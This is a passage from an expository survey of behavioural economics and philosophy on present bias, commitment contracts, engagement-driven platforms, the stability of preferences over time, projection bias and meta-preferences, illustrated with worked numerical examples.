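Nava Ashraf, Dean Karlan and Wesley Yin (2006) tested this with a bank in the Philippines. The bank offered 710 current and former clients an account that locked their money until they reached a date or sum they had chosen. The account paid no more interest than an ordinary one, but 202 clients (28%) opened it. After a year, average savings at the bank had risen by 81 percentage points more among everyone offered the account than in the control group. Women whose answers to hypothetical questions about money showed a reversal towards the present were more likely to accept. That fits the theory, but a locked account also protects money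 from relatives who ask for it, so even a person with no present bias (β = 1) might want one.

Xavier Giné, Karlan and Jonathan Zinman (2010) offered Filipino smokers a harsher contract. Smokers who signed it paid money into an account for six months and then took a urine test. If the test found nicotine, the bank gave the money to charity. 11% of the smokers offered the contract signed it. Smokers who received the offer were 3 percentage points more likely to pass the test than those who didn't receive it, and a surprise test after a year still showed an effect. If the offer helped only the people who signed, it raised their chance of passing by about 27 percentage points.

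These trials show that commitment can change behaviour, but it is much less clear whether the people who take it up are the sophisticated ones. In a 2022 study of 1,248 members of an American gym, Mariana Carrera and colleagues offered contracts that paid only if the member went often enough, with no financial advantage over an unconditional payment. Many members accepted, and they exercised more as a result. But about half of those who took a contract for more visits also took one that paid only if they went less often, which hardly anybody trying to exercise more should want.

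Taking up a contract was also only weakly related to how present-biased people were or believed themselves to be, and information that made members more aware of their inconsistency reduced demand. So some of the demand came from people who misjudged what the contract was worth to them. Carrera and colleagues estimate that offering the contracts would leave the members worse off on the whole. (A person who signs up and then fails to go to the gym simply loses the money.)

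Their result seems to conflict with that of Augenblick and colleagues, whose Berkeley subjects were more willing to bind themselves the more work they had put off, perhaps because they had just spent weeks planning the same dull tasks and then postponing them. In any case, signing a single contract is weak evidence that a person wants her later self restrained. The evidence would be stronger if she had also turned down the contract for the opposite behavior.

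### Whose judgement measures welfare

Judging whether a contract leaves people worse off requires a standard, and their present and later selves disagree about what is better. O'Donoghue and Rabin recommend the "long-run perspective", that of an imagined period before the first, when the person has nothing to decide and gives all later periods equal weight. By this standard, the woman with the report should write it in week 1, at a cost of 3. If she is sophisticated, she waits until week 2 and loses 2. If she is naive, she waits longer and loses 10.

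The judge in this imaginary period gives nothing up, however, which makes it easy for her to be patient. George Akerlof, in a 1991 analysis of procrastination, treats the extra weight on today's costs as an illusion, and if that is right, there is an error to correct. But perhaps the woman sees perfectly well what the film is worth and simply cares more about this evening than about next month. Her choices would look the same. (Whether people have a fully rational self underneath at all is a further question.)

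Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel (2009) try to avoid taking sides. They propose that one option is better for a person than another only if she never chooses the other when both are available, whatever the circumstances. We can apply their test to the woman if we let her fix the date of her report in advance.

| Choice of date | Asked a month ahead | Asked in week 1 | Asked in week 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
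| Week 1 or week 2 | week 1 (3 against 5) | week 2 (3 against 2.5) | too late to ask |
| Week 2 or week 4 | week 2 (5 against 13) | week 2 (2.5 against 6.5) | week 2 (5 against 6.5) |

The naive woman always chooses week 2 over week 4 when asked, so she did badly by ending up with week 4. Her choices between weeks 1 and 2 conflict, and Bernheim and Rangel don't say which is better for her. She passed up week 2 because she believed she would write in week 3, not because she chose week 4. Bernheim and Rangel allow an analyst to set aside choices that, like hers, rest on a mistake about the options.

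O'Donoghue and Rabin object to a related standard, under which one outcome is better only if the person prefers it from the point of view of every period. Suppose one task takes no effort and another takes enormous effort today for a benefit 1% larger. All her later selves prefer the harder task, since for them the effort is past, so the standard does not rank the effortless task as better, even if her β is 1. This objection does not apply to Bernheim and Rangel, because nobody gets to choose between the tasks after doing one of them. The problem with their approach is that it gives no ranking in the cases where present bias matters most, when a person plans one thing and then, with full information, picks another.

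Alice's two requests are such a case if she wants the burger more just because it is near. The long-run perspective then supports her first instruction, but only because all her selves value food and health in the same way and differ only in their position in time. If Alice has stopped caring about her health, her selves no longer share a valuation that the imaginary judge could apply.

### Platforms that read only clicks

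An online platform usually has much less information about a person than an economist does, because it records what she clicked on and how long she stayed but not what she planned. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, ask how well such a platform could serve its users if its operators sincerely wanted to. They compare it to a party host who sees that a guest has emptied the bowl of crisps and kindly refills it, when the guest was hoping somebody would take it away.

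In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, a user looks at one item after another. Her considered view of what her time is worth counts as her actual preference. While she still has a use for the platform, each item is worth v to her on average, and her time would be worth W elsewhere. After each item, there is a probability q that she wants to continue. There is also a probability p, which they call the "moreishness" of the content, that the item draws her on to the next by impulse, whether or not she is done.

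A visit therefore has two parts. She spends 1/(1 − q) items on average getting what she came for, and gains v − W on each. Then she spends another p/(1 − p) items unable to stop, and loses W on each. The expected utility of a visit, S, and its expected length, T, are

S = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

T = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

If S would be negative, she foresees this and stays away, so both are zero. In the next table, v = 3, W = 1 and q = 0.8, and only the moreishness varies.

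| Moreishness p | Items viewed per visit | Utility of the visit to her |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 0 | 0 (a visit would be worth −9) |

As a platform tries increasingly moreish content, visits grow longer until the user suddenly quits. The longest visits, at about 15 items, come just before she quits and are worth nothing to her. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that this pattern holds in general when only moreishness varies.

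A platform cannot tell from the length of a visit why a user stayed. Suppose her visits double from five items to ten. If the content holds her considered interest for longer (q = 0.9, p = 0), she gains 20, but if it is moreish (q = 0.8, p = 5/6), she gains only 5. Visit length can mislead even when impulse plays no part, as when a series of long instructional videos keeps a person watching although one short video would have told her what she needed.

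Moreish content may also be more valuable. If value and moreishness rise together, the user can do best at a moderate level of both, and a platform that removed everything tempting would make her worse off. Engagement is a good guide to the user's welfare when little of the content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable. To check whether these conditions hold, Kleinberg and colleagues suggest surveying users to see whether satisfaction rises or falls as visits get longer.

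The model assumes that the user's considered side is fully sophisticated. It knows how hard she will find it to leave, so she never makes a visit with a negative expected value. A partly naive user underestimates this difficulty. If p is 0.95 but she believes it is 0.8, she expects to gain 6 from each visit but loses 9, and she may keep coming back.

Real users seem to be partly naive about their self-control problems, as Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song (2022) found in an experiment with about 2,000 Americans. Some participants received an app that let them limit their own future phone use. Although they were free to set no limits, the app reduced their time on social media, browsing and video by 22 minutes a day, or 16%. Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems account for 31% of social media use. That estimate depends on their model of habit and temptation,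 while the 22-minute reduction comes directly from the experiment.

Smitha Milli and colleagues compared engagement with stated preference in an audit of Twitter published in 2025. In February 2023 they showed 806 users tweets picked by the platform's engagement-based ranking, along with the most recent tweets from accounts they followed, and asked about each one. Of the political tweets picked by the ranking, 62% expressed anger, compared with 52% of those in the chronological feed. Users did not prefer the political tweets that the ranking picked. When Milli and colleagues ranked tweets by what users said they wanted, the feed became less angry, but it may also have favoured users' own political side. Users' on-the-spot ratings were also momentary judgements, so they may differ from what users would want from their feeds on reflection.

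Better knowledge of a person's inconsistency would not by itself solve the problem, since others can use it for their own ends. In *Structural Approach to Guiding a Present-Biased Agent*, Belova, Dementiev and colleagues (2026) describe a team lead who wants a present-biased engineer (β = ½) to test a product thoroughly. He would give up if thorough testing were the plan from the start, so she removes a shortcut and adds a low-effort intermediate step. He sets out on a route with only partial testing, but halfway along he finds the thorough route more attractive and ends up doing work he would have refused at the outset.

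Users might instead try to train the platform. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) works out how much foresight that takes. In its example, a woman wants calm music while she works but is also a fan of a singer whose songs distract her. She can decide whether to start listening to a suggestion, but impulse determines how long she continues. The platform maximises listening time, so it suggests the singer. If she refused often enough, it would learn to suggest calm music, but each time she would miss a song that she would have enjoyed somewhat.

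Write r(b) for the value of calm music to her and r(a) for the lower value of the singer. If she discounts each further step by a factor γ, accepting the singer every time is worth r(a)/(1 − γ). Refusing once and getting calm music from then on is worth γr(b)/(1 − γ). Refusal pays only if γ is above r(a)/r(b), which means that her planning horizon, 1/(1 − γ), has to be longer than

r(b) / (r(b) − r(a))

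If calm music is worth 10 and the singer 5, she has to look two steps ahead. If the singer is worth 8, she has to look five ahead, since she gains less by holding out. Shirali shows that the same threshold applies whenever users like her are too few to shift the platform's default easily.

A button for showing disinterest helps, even if pressing it is a slight nuisance. If pressing it lowers her payoff by 1 and she listens to the singer for twice as long as to calm music, the threshold falls from 5 steps to 3.5, because she can make her wishes known without turning down every song. These results assume that she knows how much she values each kind of music and that the platform correctly infers how users behave, so real users probably find this harder.

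If her horizon is too short, she plays the singer all afternoon and looks like a satisfied fan in the platform's data. Yet r(a) and r(b) are the same at the end of the day as in the morning, and she still wants calm music for her work. By giving her what she chooses, the platform has acted against that preference without changing it.

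## How much preferences drift, and how well people foresee it

Shirali's model holds the music listener's tastes fixed, but real people may come to want other things over a year or a decade. Researchers measure this by asking the same people the same questions twice, and the answers nearly always differ somewhat. Some of the difference is preference drift, and some arises because people hesitate, misread questions or tick the wrong box.

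### Telling drift from noise

The usual measure is the test-retest correlation. It is 1 if people's second scores line up perfectly with their first, and 0 if the first scores are no guide to the second. Suppose each score is a person's real patience plus a random error, and the errors on the two occasions are unrelated. Then

observed correlation = reliability × correlation of the real preferences

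where reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people (taken to be the same both times). An observed correlation of 0.36 could mean that reliability is 0.36 and nobody has drifted at all. It could equally mean that reliability is 0.72 and people's real preferences in the two years correlate at only 0.5.

One way to separate drift from measurement error is to measure reliability within a single sitting, when preferences have had no time to drift. Wölbert and Riedl (2013), in *Measuring Time and Risk Preferences*, gave students 27 choices, such as €25 today or €30 in 80 days, and found that discount rates calculated from separate subsets of the questions agreed well. When some of the students were retested five to ten weeks later, their discount rates were still close to the earlier ones, with correlations between 0.61 and 0.68.

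Another way to distinguish drift from measurement noise is to vary the interval between tests. If reliability is 0.5 and real preferences keep a correlation of 0.95 from each year to the next, the observed correlation will be about 0.48 after one year and 0.30 after ten. If there is only noise, it will be 0.5 at both intervals. *Moderate Stability among Delay, Probability, and Effort Discounting in Humans* reports correlations of 0.52 to 0.59 for delay discounting between three sessions. The correlation between the first and last sessions was no lower than between neighbouring ones, which looks more like noise than drift.

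A steady group average doesn't show whether individuals' preferences are stable, because changes in opposite directions cancel out. In *The stability of care preferences following acute illness*, a study of frail older people, 43% rated extending their life as important at the start and 39% did so 24 weeks later. Yet of the 54 people who answered every time, only 61% kept the same rating throughout. The correlation between earlier and later answers can't detect a shift that everyone shares, since it would stay at 1 if everybody became more impatient by the same amount.

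### Patience from one year to the next

Meier and Sprenger (2015), in *Temporal Stability of Time Preferences*, ran their experiment at a centre in Boston that helps people on low incomes with their tax returns. In 2007 and again in 2008, visitors made 22 choices between $50 at a later date and a smaller sum, from $49 down to $14, at an earlier one. One visitor in ten was mailed a money order for what they had picked in one of those choices. The study had 1,446 usable sets of answers, but most came from people who took part only once. The evidence on whether individuals' preferences changed comes from the 203 people who gave usable answers in both years.

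The average estimates hardly changed between the two years. β was 0.71 in the first year and differed by less than 0.01 in the second, and the monthly discount factor, δ, stayed at 0.95. Individuals were less consistent. They made the same choice in both years 73% of the time, and the correlation between their choices in the two years was 0.46. The correlation was 0.36 for each person's estimated β and 0.25 for their δ.

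These correlations are not obviously high or low. Meier and Sprenger simulated people with identical and perfectly stable preferences who made random errors at about the rate found in earlier studies, and their choices correlated at 0.45, almost exactly the observed 0.46. Random error at that rate could therefore explain the observed correlation without any drift, but the error rate estimated from the Boston data was much higher and gave a correlation of only 0.09. And since the simulated people all had the same preferences, the 0.45 came entirely from differences between the questions. Almost anyone is more willing to wait for $50 when the alternative is $14 than when it is $49. So the observed 0.46 is weak evidence about whether the people who were more patient in 2007 were still more patient in 2008. The 0.36 for β is better evidence, although it rests on only three switching points per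 person.

If people's answers changed in response to events, the changes should track their circumstances. Meier and Sprenger could check this because they had the tax records. Income had risen by at least 30% for about a quarter of the 203 people and fallen by at least 30% for a sixth. Some had lost or found work, or gained or lost dependants. These changes in circumstances, together with age, sex and education, explained between 3% and 8% of the changes in people's answers. There were a few associations (unemployed people seemed to grow more patient in some of the analyses), but not enough to predict who would change and in which direction. Error is the simplest explanation, though people may also have changed for reasons that tax records didn't show.

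The Boston correlations are not unusual compared with those that *Stability of Experimental and Survey Measures of Risk, Time, and Social Preferences* (Chuang and Schechter, 2015) collected from other studies. The collected correlations for time preferences range from 0.004 to 0.75, and from 0.09 to 0.68 in comparisons with more than 100 people. They were not noticeably lower when the gap between tests was longer. Selective reporting has probably inflated these correlations, as it may have inflated estimates of present bias.

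Chuang and Schechter also analyzed their own data from villages in Paraguay, collected in several rounds between 2002 and 2010. Willingness to take risks showed no correlation between rounds. The estimate for patience was so imprecise that it was consistent with both perfect stability and none. Answers to simple survey questions about trust were much more stable, and for trust in fellow villagers, the correlation between 2002 and 2010 was no weaker than over shorter periods. Theft and loss of income had no detectable effect on any of these measures.

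The risk measure probably failed because many villagers did not understand it. One question offered them a choice between 50,000 guaraníes for certain and an even chance of 50,000 or 100,000. The gamble cannot turn out worse, but 19% refused it in one round and 27% in another, even after a second explanation. If as many again picked the gamble without understanding it, then between 38% and 54% were guessing, which is too many for the question to measure how much preferences drift.

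Similar surveys in richer countries are also hard to interpret. In *Intertemporal stability of survey-based measures of risk and time preferences*, Drichoutis and Vassilopoulos (2016) questioned a panel three times in two years and found that the averages were very stable. In the abstract they report significant instability at the individual level, but in the introduction they describe most of the measures as remarkably stable for individuals. There is no agreement on how high a correlation must be to count as stable.

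### Values over decades

A year may be too short for slow drift to show. But according to *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults*, until recently most studies that followed adults' values lasted between three months and three years, and only two earlier projects were much longer.

One of these projects followed 1,599 Dutch people, aged 16 to 84 at the start, for 12 years. Leijen, van Herk and Bardi (2022), in *Individual and generational value change in an adult population*, found that change was concentrated among Millennials, the youngest group. The importance people gave to achievement and conformity was stable, but during adulthood security and self-direction became more important, and power and stimulation less so. The other used two German panels, which ran for 18 and 26 years. Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues (2023), in *Are values stable throughout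 adulthood?*, conclude from them that values keep developing in adulthood, but more slowly than earlier in life.

Trends like these are at least partly predictable. If people generally care less about excitement as they age, a description of a 30-year-old's preferences could include a rule that lowers the weight on excitement each year, and it would still be roughly right when she is 45. But an average trend does not determine how any one person will change, so the rule would be wrong for somebody who takes up mountaineering at 44.

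### Treatment preferences in serious illness

Doctors often ask people to state in advance whether they would want resuscitation, ventilation or other life-sustaining treatment. If these preferences change, the recorded answer may be wrong by the time it is needed. Two systematic reviews, published eleven years apart, seem to disagree about how often such preferences change.

Auriemma, Nadiger and colleagues (2014), in *Stability of End-of-Life Preferences*, found 24 studies with usable figures. In 17 of them, more than 70% of preferences were stable. Hospital inpatients and seriously ill outpatients generally had more stable preferences than older adults without a serious illness, perhaps because the question was less hypothetical for them. Preferences to refuse a treatment were more stable than preferences to receive it.

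*Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill* (Murali, Poco and Malhotra, 2025) reviewed 25 later studies with 5,711 patients. In ten of these studies, at least half the patients changed their goals or preferences. Two studies found more change among cancer patients than among others, but a comparison across the 15 best studies showed no clear difference. The length of the follow-up made no clear difference either, but the share of patients who changed was 7 percentage points higher for each additional time researchers asked.

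Much of this disagreement may come from how changes are counted. Murali and colleagues count a patient as unstable if she changes her answer even once. Suppose a patient's wishes never change, but on any given day she has a 10% chance of giving an answer other than her usual one. The chance that her answers will differ at least once is 18% if researchers ask her twice, and 52% if they ask her seven times, the most in any of the studies. So a finding that half the patients changed is compatible with very little drift if they were assessed many times, but is much stronger evidence of drift if they were assessed only twice.

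However, noise probably doesn't explain all of the changes. Several of the studies link them to hopelessness, distress or a recent stay in hospital. In three of the four studies that examined it, patients who misunderstood their prognosis were more likely to change their preferences, which suggests that some were correcting a mistake about their illness and still wanted the same things. In an older study, which Murali and colleagues mention but did not include in their review, terminally ill patients reported their will to live every 12 hours, and it rose and fell with their health and mood. A review of yearly questionnaires would have missed such swings.

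Stability also depends on what people are asked about. Among the frail older people whose views on extending life were so changeable, 86% rated being comfortable the same each time, and at least 80% did so for each of the other four aims, such as staying independent and keeping out of hospital. But Murali and colleagues found no difference in how often broad goals and choices about particular treatments changed.

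### Preferences that depend on the question

So far, a wrong answer has meant a slip in reporting a preference the person already had. Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found in 1971 that people may have no existing preference on some questions. They offered people pairs of bets with nearly equal expected value. In one pair, the safer bet gave a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The riskier bet gave a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2.

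When Lichtenstein and Slovic asked people to choose between a safer and a riskier bet, many chose the safer one but set a higher minimum selling price on the riskier one. In the first experiment, 127 of 173 subjects did this for every pair in which they had chosen the safer bet. Gamblers playing with their own money in a Las Vegas casino showed the same pattern. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott suspected that poor incentives or confusion caused it, but it persisted when they tried to eliminate it in 1979.

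When people name a price for a bet, they seem to start from the amount they could win, because a price is also an amount of money, and adjust it too little for the odds. The odds count for more when they choose between bets. On this view, which Lichtenstein and Slovic called the construction of preference, people work out an answer when asked, and the form of the question influences the result. If so, the order of the numbers in a utility function depends on the method of asking. A person may still be perfectly consistent from year to year under each method, so a high test-retest correlation would not reveal the problem.

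Plott later argued that people discover their preferences through practice and feedback, and that the reversals reflect inexperience. James Cox and Grether found in 1996 that the pattern faded when people priced the bets repeatedly in a market. This is some reason to think preferences for familiar things depend less on how the question is asked. Someone who has bought coffee every morning for years probably knows whether she prefers it to tea. But few people get to practise choosing a pension or a treatment for their last illness.

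### Preferences that change because of a choice

Making a choice may change what a person wants. In 1956, Jack Brehm asked women to rate household appliances, let them choose one of two as a gift, and then asked them to rate the appliances again. Ratings rose for the chosen appliance and fell for the rejected one. For half a century, psychologists repeated this free-choice design and took the widening gap between the two ratings as evidence that people adjust their preferences to justify their choices.

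Keith Chen and Jane Risen showed in 2010 that the design produces a spread even if nobody's preferences change. Suppose a woman's real liking is 5.5 for a toaster and 4.5 for a kettle, but her first ratings are slightly off and she gives both a 5. If she is offered one of them, she will tend to take the toaster, because she likes it more. Her second ratings will be 5.5 and 4.5 on average. The gap has grown from 0 to 1, but her liking hasn't changed. The experimenter has only learned from her choice which way the first ratings were wrong. Chen and Risen tested this by having people rate everything twice before choosing. Ratings of the items they later chose had already risen between the first rating and the second.

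Later experiments removed the artefact. Tali Sharot and colleagues (2010) told people that two holiday destinations would flash on a screen too briefly to read, and asked them to pick one. The screen showed nonsense, and the experimenters assigned the "chosen" destination afterwards, so the choice could not reflect an existing preference. People rated that destination higher than before, but not when a computer had made the choice. A 2021 meta-analysis by Enisman and colleagues, limited to designs without the artefact, found an average effect of about 0.4 standard deviations.

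That effect is moderate and mostly concerns options that a person liked about equally at first. It would rarely turn a strong dislike into a liking. But it means that offering people a choice in order to record their preferences can change those preferences. Having to state her wishes may also change how a patient thinks about them. In the comparison by Murali and colleagues, studies in which patients had a planning discussion between assessments found 20 percentage points more change, but the estimate is too uncertain to rule out no effect.

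### Projecting today's state onto tomorrow

A person who foresaw her own changes could simply report them. George Loewenstein, Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin proposed in 2003 that people foresee the direction of a change but underestimate its size, and they called this projection bias. Let u(c, s) be the utility of consuming c in state s, where the state might be hunger, an addiction or a habit. A person who is now in state s′ and will later be in state s predicts that her utility will be

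predicted u(c, s) = (1 − α) u(c, s) + α u(c, s′)

If α is 0, the prediction is right. If it is 1, she expects to feel exactly as she does now.

Suppose Alice decides after lunch what to have for dinner. A salad is worth 7 to her at any time, while a burger is worth 2 when she is full and 10 when she is hungry. With an α of 0.5, she predicts that the burger will be worth 6 in the evening, so she plans to have the salad. By evening the burger is worth 10 and she orders it. Her functions for the two states have not changed since lunch, and her β may well be 1. A commitment device would be a mistake here, because if she had known after lunch how the burger would taste in the evening, she would have planned to have it. (This leaves her health out of the calculation, which the real Alice might not.)

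Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen tested such predictions in 1998 with office workers in Amsterdam. Each worker chose a snack to be delivered a week later, either at a time when they would probably be hungry or at a time when they would probably have eaten. Some chose while hungry and others just after lunch.

| State when the snack arrives | Chose while hungry | Chose while full |
|---|---|---|
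| Hungry | 78% picked an unhealthy snack | 56% |
| Full | 42% | 26% |

The workers partly allowed for their future state. Those who were full when they chose picked unhealthy snacks 30 percentage points more often if they expected to be hungry on delivery. The difference between workers who were hungry both times and workers who were full both times was 52 points, so they adjusted for a little under three fifths of it. Hungry workers choosing for a time when they would be full adjusted for about 70%. These figures are based on the shares of people choosing a snack, so they do not give α directly. When Read and van Leeuwen let the workers choose again on the day, many who had planned on a healthy snack took an unhealthy one. Present bias would also explain that change, but it can't explain the differences in the table, because all those choices were made a week ahead.

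Projection bias also affects decisions with higher stakes than choosing a snack. Michael Conlin and colleagues (2007) examined catalogue orders of winter clothing and found that people who ordered on colder days were more likely to return the clothes. They estimated α at roughly 0.3 to 0.5. Murali and colleagues attribute the instability of treatment preferences to the same bias, since a healthy person who imagines being gravely ill may be unable to set aside how she feels now.

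### The end-of-history illusion

People have daily chances to learn about their hunger, but they get far less practice at forecasting slow changes in taste and character. Jordi Quoidbach, Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson (2013) studied these slow changes in more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68. Some reported how much their personality, values or tastes had changed in the past ten years, and others predicted how much they would change in the next ten. The researchers compared the predictions of people of one age with the reports of people ten years older, so that both concerned the same decade of life. At every age, people reported more change than those ten years younger predicted. The researchers called this the end-of-history illusion.

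The error seemed to make people willing to overpay. People said they would pay an average of $129 to see their current favourite band in ten years' time, but other people would pay only $80 to see their favourite band from ten years earlier perform now.

The predictions and the reports came from different people. Forty-year-olds may exaggerate how much they have changed since they were 30, so the 30-year-olds' forecasts could be accurate. Quoidbach and colleagues addressed this with data from an American panel that had measured personality twice, about ten years apart. The measured changes were about as large as the changes people reported. But two noisy measurements differ even when the person has stayed the same, so this comparison probably overstates real change.

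Forecasts can also understate how much change people expect. Suppose a woman thinks she is equally likely to become one point more adventurous or one point less. If she fills in a personality questionnaire as her future self, her best guess is her present score. A researcher who subtracts her present score from her forecast gets zero and concludes that she expects no change, although she is sure she will change.

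A better test follows the same people from the time they make a forecast to the date it was about. Harris and Busseri (2019) did this for life satisfaction, using three waves of an American panel. They questioned whether the gap between the change people remember and the change they expect is really an illusion about the future, since faulty memory of the past can also produce it. Life satisfaction is not a preference, and long-term tests of forecasts about tastes and values are scarce. People probably underestimate some changes in what they will want, as we would expect from projection bias, but the size of the error over ten years is still unknown.

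### Which preferences hold still long enough

Fixed numbers can describe a population's average discounting for at least a year, but describing one person this way needs more caution. Because the correlation between years is 0.36, the best simple forecast for someone whose measured β was 0.20 below the average is that it will be only about 0.07 below a year later. Asking her more questions would reduce the noise and bring the forecast closer to her own score, so at present noisy measurement limits the forecast more than any proven drift does.

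An adult's basic values are probably stable enough to represent for several years, and perhaps for a decade if the description allows for the known trends. This is less likely to hold for people in their teens and twenties. A frail patient's wish to be comfortable will usually last for months, but her wish for a longer life may not, so doctors should ask again whenever her health or her understanding of it changes. For unfamiliar choices, such as those between odd bets, people probably have no single ranking to record, even within one afternoon.

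When a person's preferences vary with her state, a record of what she chose in each state is likely to be a better guide than her forecast. For example, Alice's assistant would learn more about what she will want at dinner from her choices on the last twenty evenings than from a promise she makes after lunch.

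## Whether one fixed utility function lies behind changing preferences

Suppose that over twenty evenings, Alice picks a salad when she has eaten recently and a burger when she is hungry. We could describe her as switching between two preferences, or as having one fixed preference for food that suits how hungry she is. If we could describe every change in what she wants in the second way, her earlier and later selves would never really disagree. Economists and philosophers have looked for such a fixed utility function in a fuller description of outcomes, in what people wish they wanted, in what they would want under ideal conditions, and in the pattern of their behaviour.

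### Putting the change inside the outcome

Stigler and Becker (1977), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, proposed that economists treat tastes as constant over time and similar between people. When somebody's behaviour changes, they argued, an economist should keep looking for a change in prices or incomes rather than conclude that her tastes have changed. They wanted readers to judge this assumption by how much it explains, and did not claim to prove it.

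Stigler and Becker change what the utility function is about. On their account, a person values the appreciation of music, which she produces from concert tickets, time and skill, rather than the tickets themselves. Every concert adds to her skill, which they call consumption capital, so each later hour of listening yields more appreciation. Because she now needs less time and fewer tickets to produce the same appreciation, she produces more of it, although she values it exactly as before.

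Suppose a woman spends one evening a week at either the cinema or the opera. A film is always worth 4 to her, and an opera is worth 2 + 2S, where S is her stock of listening experience. Half of the stock fades each week, and an evening at the opera adds 1. If she goes to the opera every week, the values develop like this:

| Week | Stock S | Value of the opera | Value of a film |
|---|---|---|---|
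| 1 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 5 | 4 |
| 4 | 1.75 | 5.5 | 4 |

If she could go out only once more in her life, she would choose the film in week 1 and the opera in week 4. The formula is the same and only S has grown, though her friends would say that her taste has changed. If she foresees this growth, she starts going to the opera even though she would enjoy a film more on the first evening, because over four weeks the opera gives her 16.5 in total and films give her 16. With only three weeks left, she would never start, because she would get 11 from the opera and 12 from films. Stigler and Becker explain in a similar way why the young adapt more than the old when their surroundings change permanently. Both may have the same tastes, but the old have less time to benefit from new skills.

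With a harmful addiction, the stock works in the other direction. Stigler and Becker describe a heroin user who values euphoria, but each dose makes later euphoria harder to produce. If she is reluctant to give up euphoria as this happens, she takes more and more heroin and enjoys less and less euphoria, while her tastes again stay constant.

Becker and Murphy's *A Theory of Rational Addiction* (1988) developed this into a full model. A person's utility at each moment depends on how much of the addictive good she consumes, on everything else she consumes, and on a stock that builds up as she consumes the good and decays over time. She foresees how today's consumption will affect the stock and plans accordingly. Becker and Murphy call her potentially addicted to a good if consuming more of it now would lead her to consume more later. A few stressful months can raise the stock so far that she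 stays addicted after the stress ends, even though someone with the same utility function, wealth and prices would give up the good if spared the stress.

### Whether such a function says anything

A commentary in Mises Daily objects that Stigler and Becker have merely defined changes of taste out of existence by renaming them changes in capital. The objection has a sharper form. Let h* be the complete history of what a person does in her life, and let

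U(h*) = 1, and U(h) = 0 for every other history h

Whatever Alice did, she maximised the same utility function, U. If an outcome can include anything, then everybody has a fixed utility function, and knowing that Alice has one doesn't help us predict what she will order tonight.

How damaging this is depends on what a preference is. If preferences are only summaries of behaviour, as many economists have held, U describes hers as accurately as any other function that fits what she does. Strohmaier and Messerli take preferences to be mental states that help to cause choices. On that view U misdescribes her preferences, because nothing in her mind favoured that exact history before she lived it.

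The best reply is that Stigler, Becker and Murphy restrict what can enter the utility function. In the opera example, the past matters only through S, S fades at a fixed rate, and the formula stays the same. These restrictions have testable consequences. Suppose the opera house announces in week 1 that prices will rise in week 3, by enough to make each visit from then on worth 1 less. Four weeks of opera would now give the woman 14.5, compared with 16 from films, so she goes to the cinema this week even though the price of this week's opera ticket has not changed. Somebody who thought only about the present evening would ignore the announcement. Becker and Murphy offer this response to expected prices as a main way to distinguish rational addiction from short-sighted habit.

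Smokers seem to look ahead to some extent. Becker and Murphy cite an estimate that cigarette consumption per head was 34% lower eleven years after the first Surgeon General's report on smoking, in 1964. Jonathan Gruber and Botond Kőszegi (2001) found that smokers in American states cut down when a tax rise had been announced but was not yet in effect. But they also showed that present-biased smokers would do the same, so the finding doesn't show whether smokers follow consistent plans or abandon them. The usual statistical test may not detect addiction, since milk came out as more addictive than cigarettes when Christopher Auld and Paul Grootendorst applied the test to Canadian data in 2004.

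Economists also tend to loosen the restrictions when applying them. Becker and Murphy noticed that under their original equation, everyone who has never smoked has a stock of zero. To allow for differences, they let events in a person's life add to the stock directly. That is plausible, but it lets an economist attribute any sudden new craving after a divorce to the stock. Stigler and Becker allow themselves similar freedom with advertising. On their account, an advertisement that persuades a man that a ring will bring him prestige lowers the price of prestige as he sees it, even if the claim is false. His tastes stay the same, so by this definition no advertiser could ever cause an induced preference change.

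One can also ask whether a person should choose by such a function. Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, calls the philosophical version the Unchanging Utility Solution and agrees with it in simple cases. If he enjoys lemon sorbet on Mondays and dark chocolate ice cream on Fridays, and a friend offers on Monday to bring him a tub of either on Friday, he should ask for chocolate. He values the pleasure of the taste all week, and only the flavour that provides it changes.

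It is much harder to say what stays constant for Aneri, who has to choose between joining the police and working as a conservation officer. She now values conformity slightly more than self-direction, and the conservation job suits her fairly well. Joining the police would lead her to value conformity far more, and she would then find police work a slightly better fit. The natural candidate for a constant is that she always values getting whatever she prefers at the time. If we add up how well each moment satisfies her preferences at that moment, she should join the police, however drastically the job would change her. Pettigrew thinks this gives too little weight to what she values now.

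The sum can also give too little weight to long projects. Another of Pettigrew's characters, Chinara, longs to have written a novel, but knows that writers stop caring about this once the book is done. She will never have a finished novel while she still wants one, so she should not start if she goes by the sum. Pettigrew thinks it would be quite rational for her to write the book.

### Preferences about preferences

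In 1971 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt described an addict who wants his drug and also wants not to want it. Richard Jeffrey (1974) put the idea in terms of preference. A smoker may prefer smoking to abstaining and still prefer to be someone who prefers abstaining. A preference about which preferences to have is a meta-preference, and it might stay fixed while the preferences it concerns change. If Alice wishes she did not want the burger, both at lunchtime and when she orders it at dinner, then her two selves share a meta-preference even though they disagree about what to eat.

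Pettigrew calls the corresponding rule the Utility of Utility Solution. A person gives each utility function she could have a weight that reflects how much she would like to have it, and then chooses the option with the highest weighted sum. His example is Giang, who values seriousness and sees no point in joking, but would like to be a little more like his friend Gail. Suppose Giang gives a serious evening 10 and a silly one 2, that with Gail's outlook he would give them 6 and 9, and that he puts a weight of 0.2 on his own outlook and 0.8 on hers. Then

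serious evening: 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 6 = 6.8

silly evening: 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 9 = 7.6

so he joins in the jokes, although by his present function the serious evening is far better. (This assumes that the numbers in the two functions are on the same scale.)

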